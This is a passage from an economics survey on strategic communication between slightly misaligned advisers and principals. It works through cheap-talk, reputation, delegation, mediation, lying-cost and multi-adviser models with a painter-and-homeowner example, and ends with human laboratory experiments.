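Miura and Yamashita build this process up in levels. At level 0, both people are certain there is no bias and that the other is certain of it too. The painter tells the truth and the homeowner believes him. A level-1 painter may have a bias, but he is certain he faces a level-0 homeowner who will take his figure literally, so he adds his bias to the true figure. A level-1 homeowner is certain she faces such a painter, so she subtracts the bias she thinks he has. A level-2 painter expects this subtraction and adds it back, along with his own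 bias. Higher levels continue in the same way.

The table follows a house that needs 0.40 of a drum. The limit on the bias is 0.01, and every belief about the bias is at that limit.

| Level | What the painter expects her to subtract | What he reports | What a homeowner at this level subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
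| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When a level-10 painter reports 0.50 to a level-10 homeowner, she subtracts 0.10 and orders 0.40, exactly what the house needs. Errors occur when the two misjudge each other. A trusting homeowner would order 0.50 from the same painter, and a level-10 homeowner would order 0.30 if an honest level-0 painter reported 0.40. Either way the error is 0.10, ten times the largest bias that anyone thinks possible. In general, an action at level k can miss the state by k times ε.

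Even an unbiased painter who wrongly expects the homeowner to subtract 0.10 will add 0.10 to keep her from ending up with too low a number. Miura and Yamashita suggest reading the level as a distance from the case in which both people commonly believe that there is no bias; people at higher levels aren't cleverer than the others.

There is no highest level, so errors can be arbitrarily large. Miura and Yamashita show in their Theorem 1 that for every positive ε, however small, there is a structure of beliefs with an equilibrium in which people who commonly believe that the bias is zero communicate perfectly. Under these beliefs, any action can occur in any state in every such equilibrium. The theorem allows states, messages and actions to be any real numbers, but they report a similar, slightly weaker result for bounded ranges.

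Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz had already shown that slight changes in beliefs can lead to very different play. But in their construction, people at some high level of reasoning may believe almost anything about the payoffs. In Miura and Yamashita's model, everyone knows that the bias is tiny, and everyone knows that everyone knows it.

Their chain requires an initial exaggeration. When needs come in fixed steps and everyone knows that the bias is at most half a step, full revelation remains an equilibrium, whatever either person believes about its exact size.

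### What has to go wrong together

Two misunderstandings reinforce each other in this chain. In divergent interpretation, different types of homeowner draw different conclusions from the same message. In divergent prediction, different types of painter expect different reactions to the same message. By Theorem 2, if an equilibrium lacks either one, the actions that can occur in any given state are bounded.

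To see why, suppose all painters expect the homeowner to react the same way to each message. A painter then chooses his message based only on the amount he wants, which is the need plus his bias, and not on what he thinks she believes. When she hears the message, she can work out which amounts he might want. The true need is within ε of one of them, so her beliefs about the bias can change her order only by a limited amount.

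Theorem 3 also shows that in this case the average spread of possible actions in a state approaches zero as ε does, leaving aside very unlikely extreme states. The theorem requires the distribution of states to be reasonably smooth. It limits how much the orders for the same house can vary, but this does not by itself limit the homeowner's loss. Under babbling, for example, the spread is zero because she orders the same amount for every house.

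Neither misunderstanding occurs if the two people share a common prior over the state and the bias (the same initial probabilities, known to both). The painter whose bias was equally likely to be 0.01 or −0.01 was an example. Uncertainty about the bias is therefore much less dangerous than not knowing what the other person thinks about it.

### How likely the errors are

Theorem 1 shows which actions are possible but not how probable they are, because the people in it have no common prior over one another's beliefs. Some of their beliefs are wrong, and there is no way to say how often. Miura and Yamashita therefore construct a second example in which both people's beliefs come from one common prior.

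In this example, the painter is unbiased with probability ε. Otherwise he has a bias d between −ε and ε, and the homeowner nearly always knows what it is. The probability that he is biased and she doesn't know the bias is only ε³. An uninformed homeowner is therefore almost sure that he is unbiased, so she takes his figure literally.

A biased painter can't tell whether the homeowner is informed about his bias. An informed homeowner will subtract whatever he adds, so he can get extra only from an uninformed one. Let d be the average excess he wants and q the probability that the homeowner is uninformed. He adds d/q, which is very large because q is tiny. The order then exceeds the need by d/q with probability q and by nothing otherwise, so the average excess is d.

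The homeowner's expected payoff is −(1 − ε)²/(3ε), whereas under full revelation it would be 0.

| Limit on the bias (ε) | Chance that he is biased and she doesn't know | Largest error | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | −2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 9,900 | −32.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 billion | 999,000 | −332.7 |

As the limit on the bias shrinks, the principal's expected payoff falls without bound. The errors become rarer, but they grow so fast that the average squared error still rises.

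These numbers depend on an improper prior, which treats all real numbers as equally likely states, something no genuine probability distribution can do. Under this prior no report sounds absurd, so the uninformed homeowner accepts a figure that is 9,900 too high as readily as any other. She would reject it if she knew that a house needs between zero and one drum. Miura and Yamashita call the example only a suggestive exercise. They also acknowledge that its belief structure changes with ε, and that they haven't shown that every comparable equilibrium is this bad.

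The belief structure behind Theorem 1 is just as special, since at every level it contains people who are certain of something false. Together, the results show that knowing the bias is small doesn't guarantee good advice. They give no reason to expect large errors when two people who know each other fairly well discuss quantities with sensible limits.

### Doubt about what words mean

Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, consider doubts about the other person's vocabulary. In their main illustration, a customer goes to a hardware store for a bow saw. If she doesn't know the term, she may ask for a hacksaw as the nearest thing she can name, so a clerk who hears "hacksaw" can't be sure that she wants one. Even if she knows the right term, she may not know whether the clerk knows that she knows it, and so on.

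When the two have the same payoffs, these higher layers of doubt barely lower the expected payoff. Blume and Board proved that if the clerk's best guess about the customer's vocabulary is almost always right, the best equilibrium gives nearly the same expected payoff as it would if her vocabulary were common knowledge. The customer can use the best code for the words she has, and the clerk can interpret her by the code that fits his best guess, which works whenever that guess is right. In a team the best available plan is always an equilibrium, so the best equilibrium does at least as well as this plan.

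The average can hide losses in particular situations. In one example, the pair earn 8.33 instead of 8.67 when they have many layers of knowledge about her vocabulary but not common knowledge. Those situations are unlikely, and the pair's plan suits the more common ones.

With different payoffs, the same doubts can end communication. Blume and Board give an example that we can read as two partners deciding whether to invest in a project. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, and only one partner knows which. She sends a message, and then both choose at the same time. The table gives their payoffs when the project is good, with hers first.

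| | He invests | He holds back |
|---|---|---|
| She invests | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
| She holds back | 2, −10 | 1, 1 |

When the project is bad, anyone who invests loses 10, and both partners do best by holding back, which earns them 1 each. If everyone knows that she can say either "invest" or "hold back," she can report honestly, and each partner earns 2 on average.

Suppose she may know only one of the two words. A partner who can't rule this out doesn't trust her message, so he holds back. If she knows both words but thinks he probably has this doubt, she holds back too. When the project is good, she would still like to tell him to invest, because his investing would raise her payoff from 1 to 2. A partner who thinks she is probably in this situation can't trust the word "invest" either, so he also holds back. The same argument applies at every further layer of beliefs, so both always hold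 back and earn 1, even when he knows that she knows that he knows that she knows both words.

This collapse depends on her wanting him to invest when she won't. Blume and Board consider different payoffs, under which a partner who holds back gains nothing from the other's investment. They show that with these payoffs, messages become useful again once the partners have enough layers of knowledge.

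In this example, the partners' payoffs differ by 12 if only one of them invests in the good project, so the conflict isn't small. Blume and Board's results therefore show that doubt about language is nearly harmless in a team and can be disastrous when interests clash, but not what happens when interests differ only slightly.

### A small chance of a large bias

If a homeowner suspects that the painter works for a paint shop, even an honest painter may lie because he wants to be trusted. Stephen Morris studied this effect in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001). His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, a policymaker may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other subjects. So she may recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

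In paint terms, suppose each of two houses needs either no paint or a full drum, with equal probability. The painter inspects the first house and forms an impression that is right three times out of four. He reports "none" or "a full drum," the homeowner orders any amount she likes, and she then learns what the house needed. They do the same for the second house. A good painter has the same payoff as the homeowner, while a bad one always wants the largest possible order.

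The painter has no reason to protect his reputation at the second house, because the relationship ends there. In the informative equilibrium, the good painter reports his impression and the bad one says "a full drum" whatever he has seen. If the painter is bad with probability 0.1, the homeowner responds to "a full drum" by ordering 0.70 of a drum, instead of the 0.75 she would order if she were sure he was good. Her doubt reduces the value of the advice to her by about 18 percent. A better reputation would make the good painter's advice more effective, so he wants one for her sake as well as his own.

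At the first house, only saying "none" helps the painter's reputation. Bad painters say "a full drum" more often than good ones, so saying it always lowers her confidence that he is good. If bad painters say it every time, her confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.87 when the report is right and to 0.69 when it is wrong, while "none" raises it to 1 even if he is mistaken.

A good painter who thinks that the house needs a full drum must therefore choose between the right order now and more influence later. If he cares enough about the second house, he says "none." But once good painters often say "none" falsely, the homeowner learns less from that answer and barely reduces her order when she hears it. Lying then does less harm at the first house, so the good painter has even more reason to lie. Morris proved that if the second decision is important enough compared with the first, no information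 passes in the first period, so the good painter also fails to distinguish himself.

### How unlikely the bad adviser can be

The result holds for any positive chance that the adviser is bad, but the smaller that chance is, the more important the second decision has to be. We can use Morris's model to calculate when the good painter stops being willing to always tell the truth. The table assumes the same three-in-four accuracy and a bad painter who always says "a full drum," as he does if both houses matter equally to him.

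| Chance that the painter is bad | How many times as important the second house must be before full honesty fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 |
| 10% | 84 |
| 1% | about 4,200 |

Partly honest equilibria can exist between these points and the point where communication stops completely. The honest equilibrium fails only if the later decision is important enough relative to the current one. When bad advisers are rare, cutting their probability to a tenth raises that threshold nearly a hundredfold. So for any fixed importance of the two decisions, the honest equilibrium survives if the chance of a bad adviser is small enough. Morris observes that all information is lost only when the current decision matters relatively little.

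He weighs this cost against two benefits of the adviser's concern for reputation. A bad adviser may give less biased advice to look good, and the principal may learn which type of adviser she has. The principal gains on balance if the good adviser still tells the truth in equilibrium, but she gets neither benefit if no information passes in the first period.

This result depends on several assumptions. If the painter could measure the need perfectly, the homeowner could treat any wrong report as proof that he was bad, and both types would tell the truth if they cared enough about the second house. The bias must also have a known direction. If a bad painter simply wanted the opposite of what the homeowner wants, honesty would carry no penalty. A painter who dislikes lying for its own sake would also be harder to silence, because he would still dislike lying as his words lost their meaning.

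### The mechanic nobody hires

The damage can be worse when clients are free to go elsewhere. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an expert whose concern to look good destroys all the gains from trade. In its example, only a car mechanic can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Future motorists see which repairs he has done, but not which repairs the cars needed.

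Suppose motorists refuse to hire a mechanic once the chance that he is bad exceeds some limit. When the chance is just below this limit, a good mechanic won't replace an engine, even in a car that needs it, because one more replacement would push the chance over the limit. He gives every car a tune-up instead. Motorists foresee this and don't hire him, so the limit must be lower than we supposed. The same reasoning applies to each lower limit, until no one hires him at all.

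Any positive chance of a bad mechanic is enough if the good one cares enough about future business. In Morris's game, a rare bad type did little harm unless the next decision was far more important than the present one. Here, the future matters that much because the mechanic has many future customers to consider.

Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss if they all have long-run objectives. Each motorist in the example cares only about her own car, so she won't take a risk to find out whether the mechanic is good. A company with a fleet of cars might take that risk, because it would benefit from what it learned.

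*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) identifies the features that produce this failure in a broader class of games. Clients must be free not to participate, and every action that would make them want to participate must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad expert. The paper also allows for experts committed to the ideal conduct, such as mechanics who always do the right repair. If these are common enough, reputation need not be harmful. But when committed experts of every kind are rare, the failure can occur even if the ideal ones are fairly common compared with the bad ones.

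This makes the mechanic's problem serious for an expert with many short-term clients. It is less relevant to a single principal who has to decide with or without advice.

### Raising the stakes gradually

Starting with unimportant decisions can keep communication going despite doubts. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show when this works, but in their model the receiver has the private information about the conflict. The painter openly wants each order to match the need. The homeowner may want the same, or she may secretly want b drums more, and the painter assigns probability p to the second case.

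Consider a single house that needs either no paint or a full drum. If it needs a full drum and the painter says so, an unbiased homeowner gets it right and a biased one orders b too much. If he says "none," the unbiased homeowner orders a drum too little and the biased one misses by b − 1. His expected loss is pb² if he tells the truth and p(b − 1)² + (1 − p) if he lies. Truth is at least as good when

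p ≤ 1/(2b).

He tells her nothing if the expected bias, p times b, is more than half the step between the two possible needs. The chance that she is biased can therefore be at most one half if b is 1, and at most one tenth if b is 5, for him to tell her anything.

If they have several decisions to make, a biased homeowner has a reason at first to order the amount the painter wants. Once she orders too much, he knows that she is biased and stops giving her information. Ordering the amount he wants lowers her payoff by b² times the importance of the current decision, while losing his advice lowers it by ¼ times the importance of the next one. These losses are equal when each decision is 4b² times as important as the one before, so the stakes should rise if b is above ½.

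With b = 1 and p = 0.6, for example, the painter would say nothing if there were only one decision. If the same total stakes are instead split over two decisions, with 20 percent on the first and 80 percent on the second, a biased homeowner over-orders at the first house one time in three. The overall chance of an excessive order there is 0.2, which is low enough for the painter to tell the truth. If she orders the right amount, the chance that she is biased falls from 0.6 to 0.5, just low enough for him to tell the truth again.

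The split lowers the painter's expected loss from 0.85 to 0.56, a biased homeowner's from 0.25 to 0.20, and an unbiased homeowner's from 0.25 to zero. With more decisions, the method works even when the homeowner is more likely to be biased. If b = 1 and she is 90 percent likely to be biased, four decisions are enough for the painter to be honest from the start and stay honest until she over-orders.

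Atakan and colleagues proved that, when the receiver's reputation is bad enough, this arrangement is the best equilibrium for both sides among those in which behavior doesn't depend on whether the sender lied in the past. It requires precise control over the stakes, which can become very uneven. With ten decisions and b = 1, the first decision carries about three millionths of the total stakes and the last carries three quarters.

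The remedy is also only partial. Gradually rising stakes keep the painter informative, but a biased homeowner still wants to over-order. Even if she has behaved well until the last and largest decision, she will over-order then because she no longer has a reputation to protect.

The same schedule may not help when the painter is the one under suspicion. In Morris's game, an honest adviser lies because later decisions matter much more than the present one. If a homeowner tests a new painter on a trivial job before a very large one, he may give her a report meant to protect his reputation, which tells her little about the walls.

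## Delegation, commitment and other ways to reduce the loss

Raising the stakes gradually changes how much each decision matters, but the agent still advises and the principal still decides. The principal's loss from a given bias depends heavily on this arrangement. With a bias of 0.01, the homeowner loses 0.0033 if she places the order herself after listening to the painter, 0.0001 if he places it, and nothing if he can commit to telling her the truth.

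### What a nearly aligned agent can cost when he decides

Suppose the homeowner lets the painter order the paint. Let P(x) be her expected payoff from a plan x and A(x) be his, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε, the payoff gap. Her favorite plan is p and his is q, so he carries out q. Then

P(q) ≥ A(q) − ε ≥ A(p) − ε ≥ P(p) − 2ε.

The first and last steps each switch from one payoff to the other and lose at most ε. The middle step holds because he likes q at least as much as p. She therefore loses at most 2ε compared with her favorite plan.

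The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the payoffs. It also covers plans that involve several decisions, as long as the agent has all the relevant information and controls every action. In the number-picking game, the principal lost a third of the team optimum because of a tiny payoff gap, since each player chose one number. If the agent chooses both numbers, he makes them match, and she loses only ε.

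No bound on the loss smaller than 2ε holds in general. If two plans are worth 2ε and 0 to the principal but both are worth ε to the agent, he may well pick the one worth 0 to her.

When payoffs are smooth, the bound is far larger than the actual loss. At a bias of 0.01, ε is 0.0201, so the bound allows a loss of 0.0402, about 400 times the actual loss of 0.0001. Her payoff is flat at its peak, so a small departure barely reduces it. If the second derivative of her payoff never exceeds M in size, an action b away from her ideal reduces her payoff by at most ½Mb². In the paint example, M is 2, so the loss is at most b².

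A payoff with a kink at its peak has no flat part, so the loss is proportional to b. Delegation still helps a great deal. The painter in the earlier example minds a shortage twice as much as a surplus and has a tiny upward bias. His best advice leaves an average error of a twelfth of a drum, but if he has measured the walls exactly and places the order himself, he gets it almost right.

### Why suspicion costs more than the biased order

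The homeowner loses at least (b − b²)/3 when she relies on the painter's best advice and b² when she delegates. Delegation is therefore better whenever b is below ¼, which includes every bias at which cheap talk can convey any information. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, attributes this result to Dessein (2002), who described the choice as one between losing information and losing control. Dessein also showed, beyond this example, that delegation is better when the agent's bias is small enough. Dilmé credits Ottaviani (2000) with a similar finding and extends it to general smooth payoffs.

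If the homeowner orders whatever amount the painter names, he names the amount he wants and she loses 0.0001. If she is free to revise the order, she will try to recover that 0.0001 by subtracting a hundredth of a drum. He will then exaggerate to compensate, she will discount further, and so on until only vague statements are credible. She loses far more from being free to correct the small distortion than from the distortion itself, so a gullible homeowner who took every figure literally would do better than a rational one.

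Delegation therefore works only if she can commit to accepting his choice. If she can still change his order after seeing it, the order is only advice.

### A neutral mediator

The homeowner might prefer to keep the decision and ask a neutral third party to mediate. The painter reports privately to the mediator, who then recommends an order to the homeowner. Both people know the rule the mediator uses, which may involve chance. Goltsman and colleagues (2009) studied such impartial mediators. We can calculate the most that a mediator could achieve here.

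Let L be the homeowner's average loss and U(s) the painter's expected payoff when the house needs s. The homeowner follows a recommendation only if it equals the average need of the houses that receive it, so the painter's average payoff is −L − b², as it is with direct advice.

His incentives give a second expression for the same average. Since he could always report a slightly different need, his payoff must change with s at the rate 2(ā(s) − s − b), where ā(s) is the average order for a house that needs s. Starting from U(0), adding up these changes and averaging over all houses gives U(0) − b + 2L. Setting the two expressions equal gives

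3L = b − b² − U(0).

U(0) can't be positive, because the painter's best possible payoff is zero. Her loss is therefore at least b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 0.01 this bound is 0.0033, and the loss under ordinary advice is at most 0.000001 higher.

A mediator is more useful at larger biases. When b is ¼, direct advice conveys no information. With a mediator, the painter reports either "a little" or "a lot." The mediator always passes on "a little," but changes "a lot" to "a little" one time in ten. The homeowner then orders 0.25 after "a little" and 0.583 after "a lot," and the painter says "a little" exactly when the house needs less than a sixth of a drum. Her loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625, the lowest the bound allows. The random changes help because they raise the order that follows "a little," which makes that message acceptable to painters of small houses. Delegation gives the same loss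 at this bias. At any smaller bias, even the best mediator does worse than delegation, because the homeowner must be willing to follow each recommendation.

### Delegation with a cap

The homeowner can also let the painter order any amount up to a limit c. The painter orders s + b when that is within the limit, and c otherwise. Raising the limit slightly changes the order only for houses that need more than c − b. The best limit equals the average need of those houses, (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

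With this cap, the painter gets the extra he wants for houses that need up to 1 − 2b, and each costs her b². For the rest he orders 1 − b, and the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little. The average squared error in this group is b²/3. Her loss is therefore

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b · b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias | Advice | Lower limit with a mediator | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
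|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss from full delegation, which is about 1.3 percent at a bias of 0.01. It matters more when the bias is large. Without a cap, the homeowner does better to ignore the painter and order half a drum once the painter's bias exceeds about 0.29, but the best cap keeps delegation worthwhile up to a bias of one half.

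### When delegation is a mistake

A cap also protects her if she is wrong about the bias. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a paint shop is paying the painter to order ten drums. The squared error would be about 90, so this chance adds 0.9 to her expected loss, more than ten times what she would lose by ignoring him. If he can order at most one drum, the same chance adds 0.0033, which is still as much as she loses from coarse advice when the bias is 0.01. An organization that delegates because the bias is probably tiny therefore needs to limit what the agent can do in case the bias is large.

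Delegation also doesn't use what the principal knows and the agent doesn't. Suppose the right order depends partly on how much old paint is in the homeowner's garage, which only she knows. If she asks the painter for advice, she can combine it with what she knows. If she delegates, she loses b² plus the variance of the amount in the garage. With a bias of 0.01, delegation is better only if that variance is below 0.0032, a standard deviation of about 0.057 of a drum. She could tell him the amount first, but she would have a reason to shade her report to offset his bias, and he would have a reason to discount it.

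### An agent who can bind himself

Suppose instead that the homeowner keeps the decision and the painter can commit to a reporting rule, which he fixes and announces before he sees the walls. Whatever rule he chooses, she will still order the average need that each message implies, so his expected loss is again hers plus b². The best rule for him is therefore the best rule for her. He commits to full revelation and she loses nothing, however large the bias is.

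This usually still holds when his bias varies with the state. Let B(s) be the extra amount he wants when the house needs s. Using one message for several states, instead of revealing them, raises his expected loss by the variance of s among those states plus twice the covariance of s and B(s). This sum can't be negative if s/2 + B(s) rises with s, so he reveals everything unless his bias falls by more than half a drum for each extra drum the house needs. A central banker who wants investors to respond only slightly less to current conditions would therefore commit to full disclosure, even though the same banker's cheap talk would be vague.

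The 2ε bound also applies to commitment if we treat a plan as a reporting rule together with the principal's best response to it. The agent likes his chosen plan at least as much as the team-optimal one, so the same three steps limit the principal's loss to 2ε. These steps work even if the channel between agent and principal is noisy and full revelation is impossible.

### Commitment over a noisy channel

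Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They study a sender who knows which of two states is true and chooses a signal level for each, within a power limit. The receiver guesses the state from the signal plus random noise. They conclude that equilibrium behavior near the team case is robust to small differences in the costs of errors when the sender and receiver choose simultaneously (a Nash equilibrium), but not when the sender can commit.

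Suppose one wall in four is rotten, and a painter reports on each wall to the homeowner over a bad telephone line. The homeowner counts a needless repair and a missed case of rot as a loss of 1 each. The painter counts missed rot as 1 but a needless repair as 1.1. If the homeowner hears nothing useful, she doesn't repair.

She repairs a wall when she thinks the chance of rot is above 50 percent, but he wants her to repair only when it is above about 52 percent. On a very noisy line, nearly every report that leads her to repair leaves her estimate barely above 50 percent, so many of the repairs are ones he doesn't want. If he can commit, he then prefers to send the same signal for every wall. The conditions given by Sarıtas and colleagues imply that this happens when the largest possible gap between his two signals is less than about 0.35 standard deviations of the noise.

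Without commitment, he takes how she interprets signals as given. He wants her to repair the wall if it is rotten and leave it alone if it is sound, so he makes the two signals as different as he can. The small disagreement about costs doesn't affect this choice, which would change only if his preference reversed in one of the states. An informative equilibrium therefore exists at every signal strength, although babbling is also an equilibrium. Commitment changes the outcome because it lets him promise to stay silent.

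This fragility has only small consequences when the payoffs are close. On any given line, a small enough payoff difference changes nothing. If the painter counts a needless repair as 1.01, he stops reporting only when the signal gap is below about 0.1 standard deviations. He also stops only where his reports were nearly worthless to the principal, and in the example they were saving her about 0.00003 per wall at that point. His behavior can change abruptly, but her loss still shrinks to zero with the payoff gap, as the 2ε bound requires.

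Some disagreements have no effect. Sarıtas and colleagues also consider a sender whose goal matches the receiver's with probability α and is the exact opposite otherwise. The sender's expected cost is 1 − α plus (2α − 1) times the receiver's probability of error. When α is above one half, this is a constant plus a positive multiple of the receiver's cost, much like the fixed salary and profit share that Groves described, so the two behave exactly like a team.

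### When lying has a price

Few agents can commit completely, but many lose something by lying. Kartik mentions penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying figures and a dislike of lying. In his main example, which has the same payoffs as the paint example, an agent who claims m when the truth is s loses k(m − s)², where a larger k means a greater loss from the same lie.

With k = ¼, a false claim lowers the painter's payoff by a quarter as much as an error of the same size in the order. If the homeowner could infer the truth from each claim, making the house seem slightly larger would benefit the painter at a rate of 2b. His penalty for lying would rise at a rate of 2k times the amount by which he already exaggerates. These rates are equal when he exaggerates by b/k, or 0.04 at a bias of 0.01. For a house that needs 0.40, he says 0.44, and she correctly orders 0.40. He exaggerates less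 about the very smallest houses.

This fails near the top of the range, because he can't claim more than a full drum. He claims a full drum for every house that needs more than 0.96 of one, so she can't tell these houses apart. Kartik proved that no lying cost in this model is high enough to eliminate this group completely.

When k is ¼, the group covers at most the top 4b of the range, so her loss is at most (4b)³/12, or 16b³/3. At a bias of 0.01, this bound is about 0.000005, a twentieth of her loss from delegation. The bound stays below b², her loss from delegation, when b is less than 3/16. Kartik proved that communication beats delegation in this range of biases for any k of at least ¼, and his numerical results extend this to every positive bias. Dessein's ranking of delegation above advice therefore depends on there being little penalty for lying.

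The painter gains too. He loses about 0.0004 by exaggerating and another 0.0001 because she doesn't order the extra he wants, compared with 0.0034 from vague advice. He would be better off telling the truth if she expected it, but she expects exaggeration, so a truthful report of 0.40 would lead her to order less.

Gullible listeners can have a similar effect. If one homeowner in five takes every claim literally, a wild exaggeration leads to a bad order in those cases, which deters exaggeration about as much as a k of ¼ would. As k approaches zero, however, honest reporting disappears and the coarse intervals of cheap talk return.

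### Reports tied to a private standard

In practice, an agent may be worse off when his report departs from his own working standard, rather than from the truth. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who must justify a price target with a valuation model that clients can't see. The model's output is a private anchor, which usually rises with the state but also contains noise. The analyst's payoff falls as his report moves further from this anchor.

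Even a tiny reporting cost can support almost full revelation if reports are unbounded and the principal's response converges in a particular way as the cost shrinks. When the cost of departing from the anchor is small, the agent exaggerates enormously, and more so in higher states. Reports for different states are then so far apart that the noise in the anchor hardly matters. If the cost is exactly zero, the game is ordinary cheap talk.

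This precision leaves the agent worse off. Bertomeu's formula adds up the agent's incentives to exaggerate from the lowest state to the true one, and the expected reporting cost approaches the average of that sum over all possible true states. The painter's incentive is 2b at every point, so the sum for a house that needs s is 2bs, and the average is b. With a bias of 0.01, the painter would lose about 0.0101 in total, three times his loss from vague advice, while the homeowner would gain only 0.0033. Very weak penalties for inflated reports can therefore hurt the agent more than the moderate ones in Kartik's example, because they don't keep the exaggeration small.

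If the reporting cost stays fixed while the bias shrinks, anchored reports lose their advantage because the noise in the anchor remains. In one of Bertomeu's examples with normally distributed states, about 11 percent of the principal's initial variance remains, whatever the bias. The agent can do better by adding a cheap-talk label, such as "buy" or "hold," to the anchored number. But Bertomeu proved that when the bias is small enough, both parties do better with labels alone than with the combination. The number adds little detail within an already narrow category, and including it makes the categories slightly wider. At moderate biases, combining the two can work better than using either alone.

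### Two advisers

A principal who can neither delegate nor penalize lies can consult a second adviser. Krishna and Morgan, and separately Battaglini, showed that two advisers who both observe the state exactly can reveal it fully if the range of states is large enough. In some of these arrangements, the principal punishes any mismatch between the reports with an action that both advisers dislike. These arrangements fail if the advisers sometimes make honest mistakes, because their reports can then differ even when neither is lying.

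In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) avoid this by giving each adviser half of a code. The small version below, based on their idea, divides the possible needs into ninths of a drum. One painter reports a letter and the other reports a color.

| Ninth of the range | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
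| First painter | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Second painter | red | green | blue | green | blue | red | blue | red | green |

If a house is in the fifth ninth, the painters say "B" and "blue." Each message alone leaves three widely separated possibilities, but together they identify the ninth. If the first painter lies and says "A," the homeowner orders for the seventh ninth. A lie by one painter always moves the order by at least two ninths of a drum, which is too far to benefit a painter who wants at most an extra eighteenth. Every combination of messages describes a possible house, so the code works without punishments.

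At a bias of 0.05, the homeowner loses about 0.0010 with this code, compared with 0.0025 under delegation and 0.0159 with the best advice from one painter. The code can be finer when the bias is smaller. At a bias of 0.01, 47 letters and 47 colors would divide the range into 2,209 parts and reduce her loss to almost nothing.

Ambrus and Lu prove that if the range is large enough relative to the biases, equilibria of this type come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the advisers' mistakes become rare. They conclude that consulting several advisers can then be strictly better than delegating to one.

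When the bias b is small, mistakes must be very rare for the code to beat delegation, because delegation already loses so little. Suppose each painter has a small chance e of reading the wrong house, which makes his report unrelated to the right one. With a fine code, one wrong half can send the order anywhere in the range, and the homeowner loses roughly e/3. If she delegates to one painter, she loses roughly b² + e/6. The code is better only if e is below about 6b², or 6 mistakes in 10,000 at a bias of 0.01.

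Small measurement errors cause a different problem. If the true need is near the border between the fifth and sixth ninths, one painter may report "B" for the fifth and the other "red" for the sixth. The homeowner would then order for the eighth. Ambrus and Lu show that a mediator can solve this under some conditions. Under narrower conditions, one adviser can also solve it by announcing, in an earlier round of messages, borders that keep both readings inside the same part.

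The code also protects the homeowner only against a painter who lies alone. If both painters want slightly more paint and can coordinate their reports, they can report the next higher part whenever that benefits them, and she cannot detect the lie.

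## Experiments with people and language models

The calculations so far assume that the painter lies whenever he gains anything by it and that the homeowner correctly allows for the lying. At a bias of 0.01, his best lie to a trusting homeowner gains him only 0.0001, and a real painter might not bother. Experimenters have put people, and recently language models, in the painter's position to test whether advice degrades as the theory predicts.

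### People reveal less as interests diverge

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) pioneered direct tests of Crawford and Sobel's theory in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. The sender (the agent) saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent the receiver (the principal) either one number or a run of consecutive numbers. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 4. As the players' preferences moved apart, the receiver's choice matched the number the sender saw less often, as the theory predicts.

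The design made it hard to tell which equilibrium people were playing. A receiver who learns nothing is indifferent between 2 and 3. If she breaks the tie by following the message, half the time her choices under babbling look the same as under full revelation. Each pair also played three rounds together, so players may have cared about their reputations.

Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003) avoided both problems. (The figures here are from the working paper; the journal version appeared in 2006.) The players, mostly UCLA undergraduates, never met the same partner twice. The state s was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and the receiver could choose any whole number a from 1 to 9. She earned 110 − 10 × |a − s|^1.4 points, and the sender earned 110 − 10 × |a − s − d|^1.4, where d was his bias.

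The table gives the best equilibrium's prediction first and the actual result second. The third and fourth columns are correlations. The last column gives the receiver's loss as a share of the value of perfect information to her, which is the 38.4-point difference between full revelation and babbling.

| Bias d | States the sender groups together in the best equilibrium | State and message | State and action | Share of information's value lost |
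|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0% / 21% |
| 1.2 | 1–3 and 5–9 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 38% / 43% |
| 2 | 3–9 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 59% / 68% |
| 4 | All | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.21 | 100% / 115% |

Every measure gets worse as the bias grows, and the receivers' losses stay fairly close to the prediction, but the players weren't following the equilibrium. At a bias of 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, yet when senders said "1," the state was 1 in 61 percent of cases. Economists call this overcommunication, meaning messages reveal more than even the best equilibrium allows.

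At the middle biases, the size of the excess depends on how we code the equilibrium messages. Cai and Wang assume that a sender who groups 1 and 3 together says "1" or "3" at random. If he always used a single word for each group, the predicted correlations between state and message would be 0.87 and 0.71, only slightly below the observed 0.90 and 0.73. At a bias of 4, the predicted correlation is zero under any coding, so the evidence of an excess is much stronger there.

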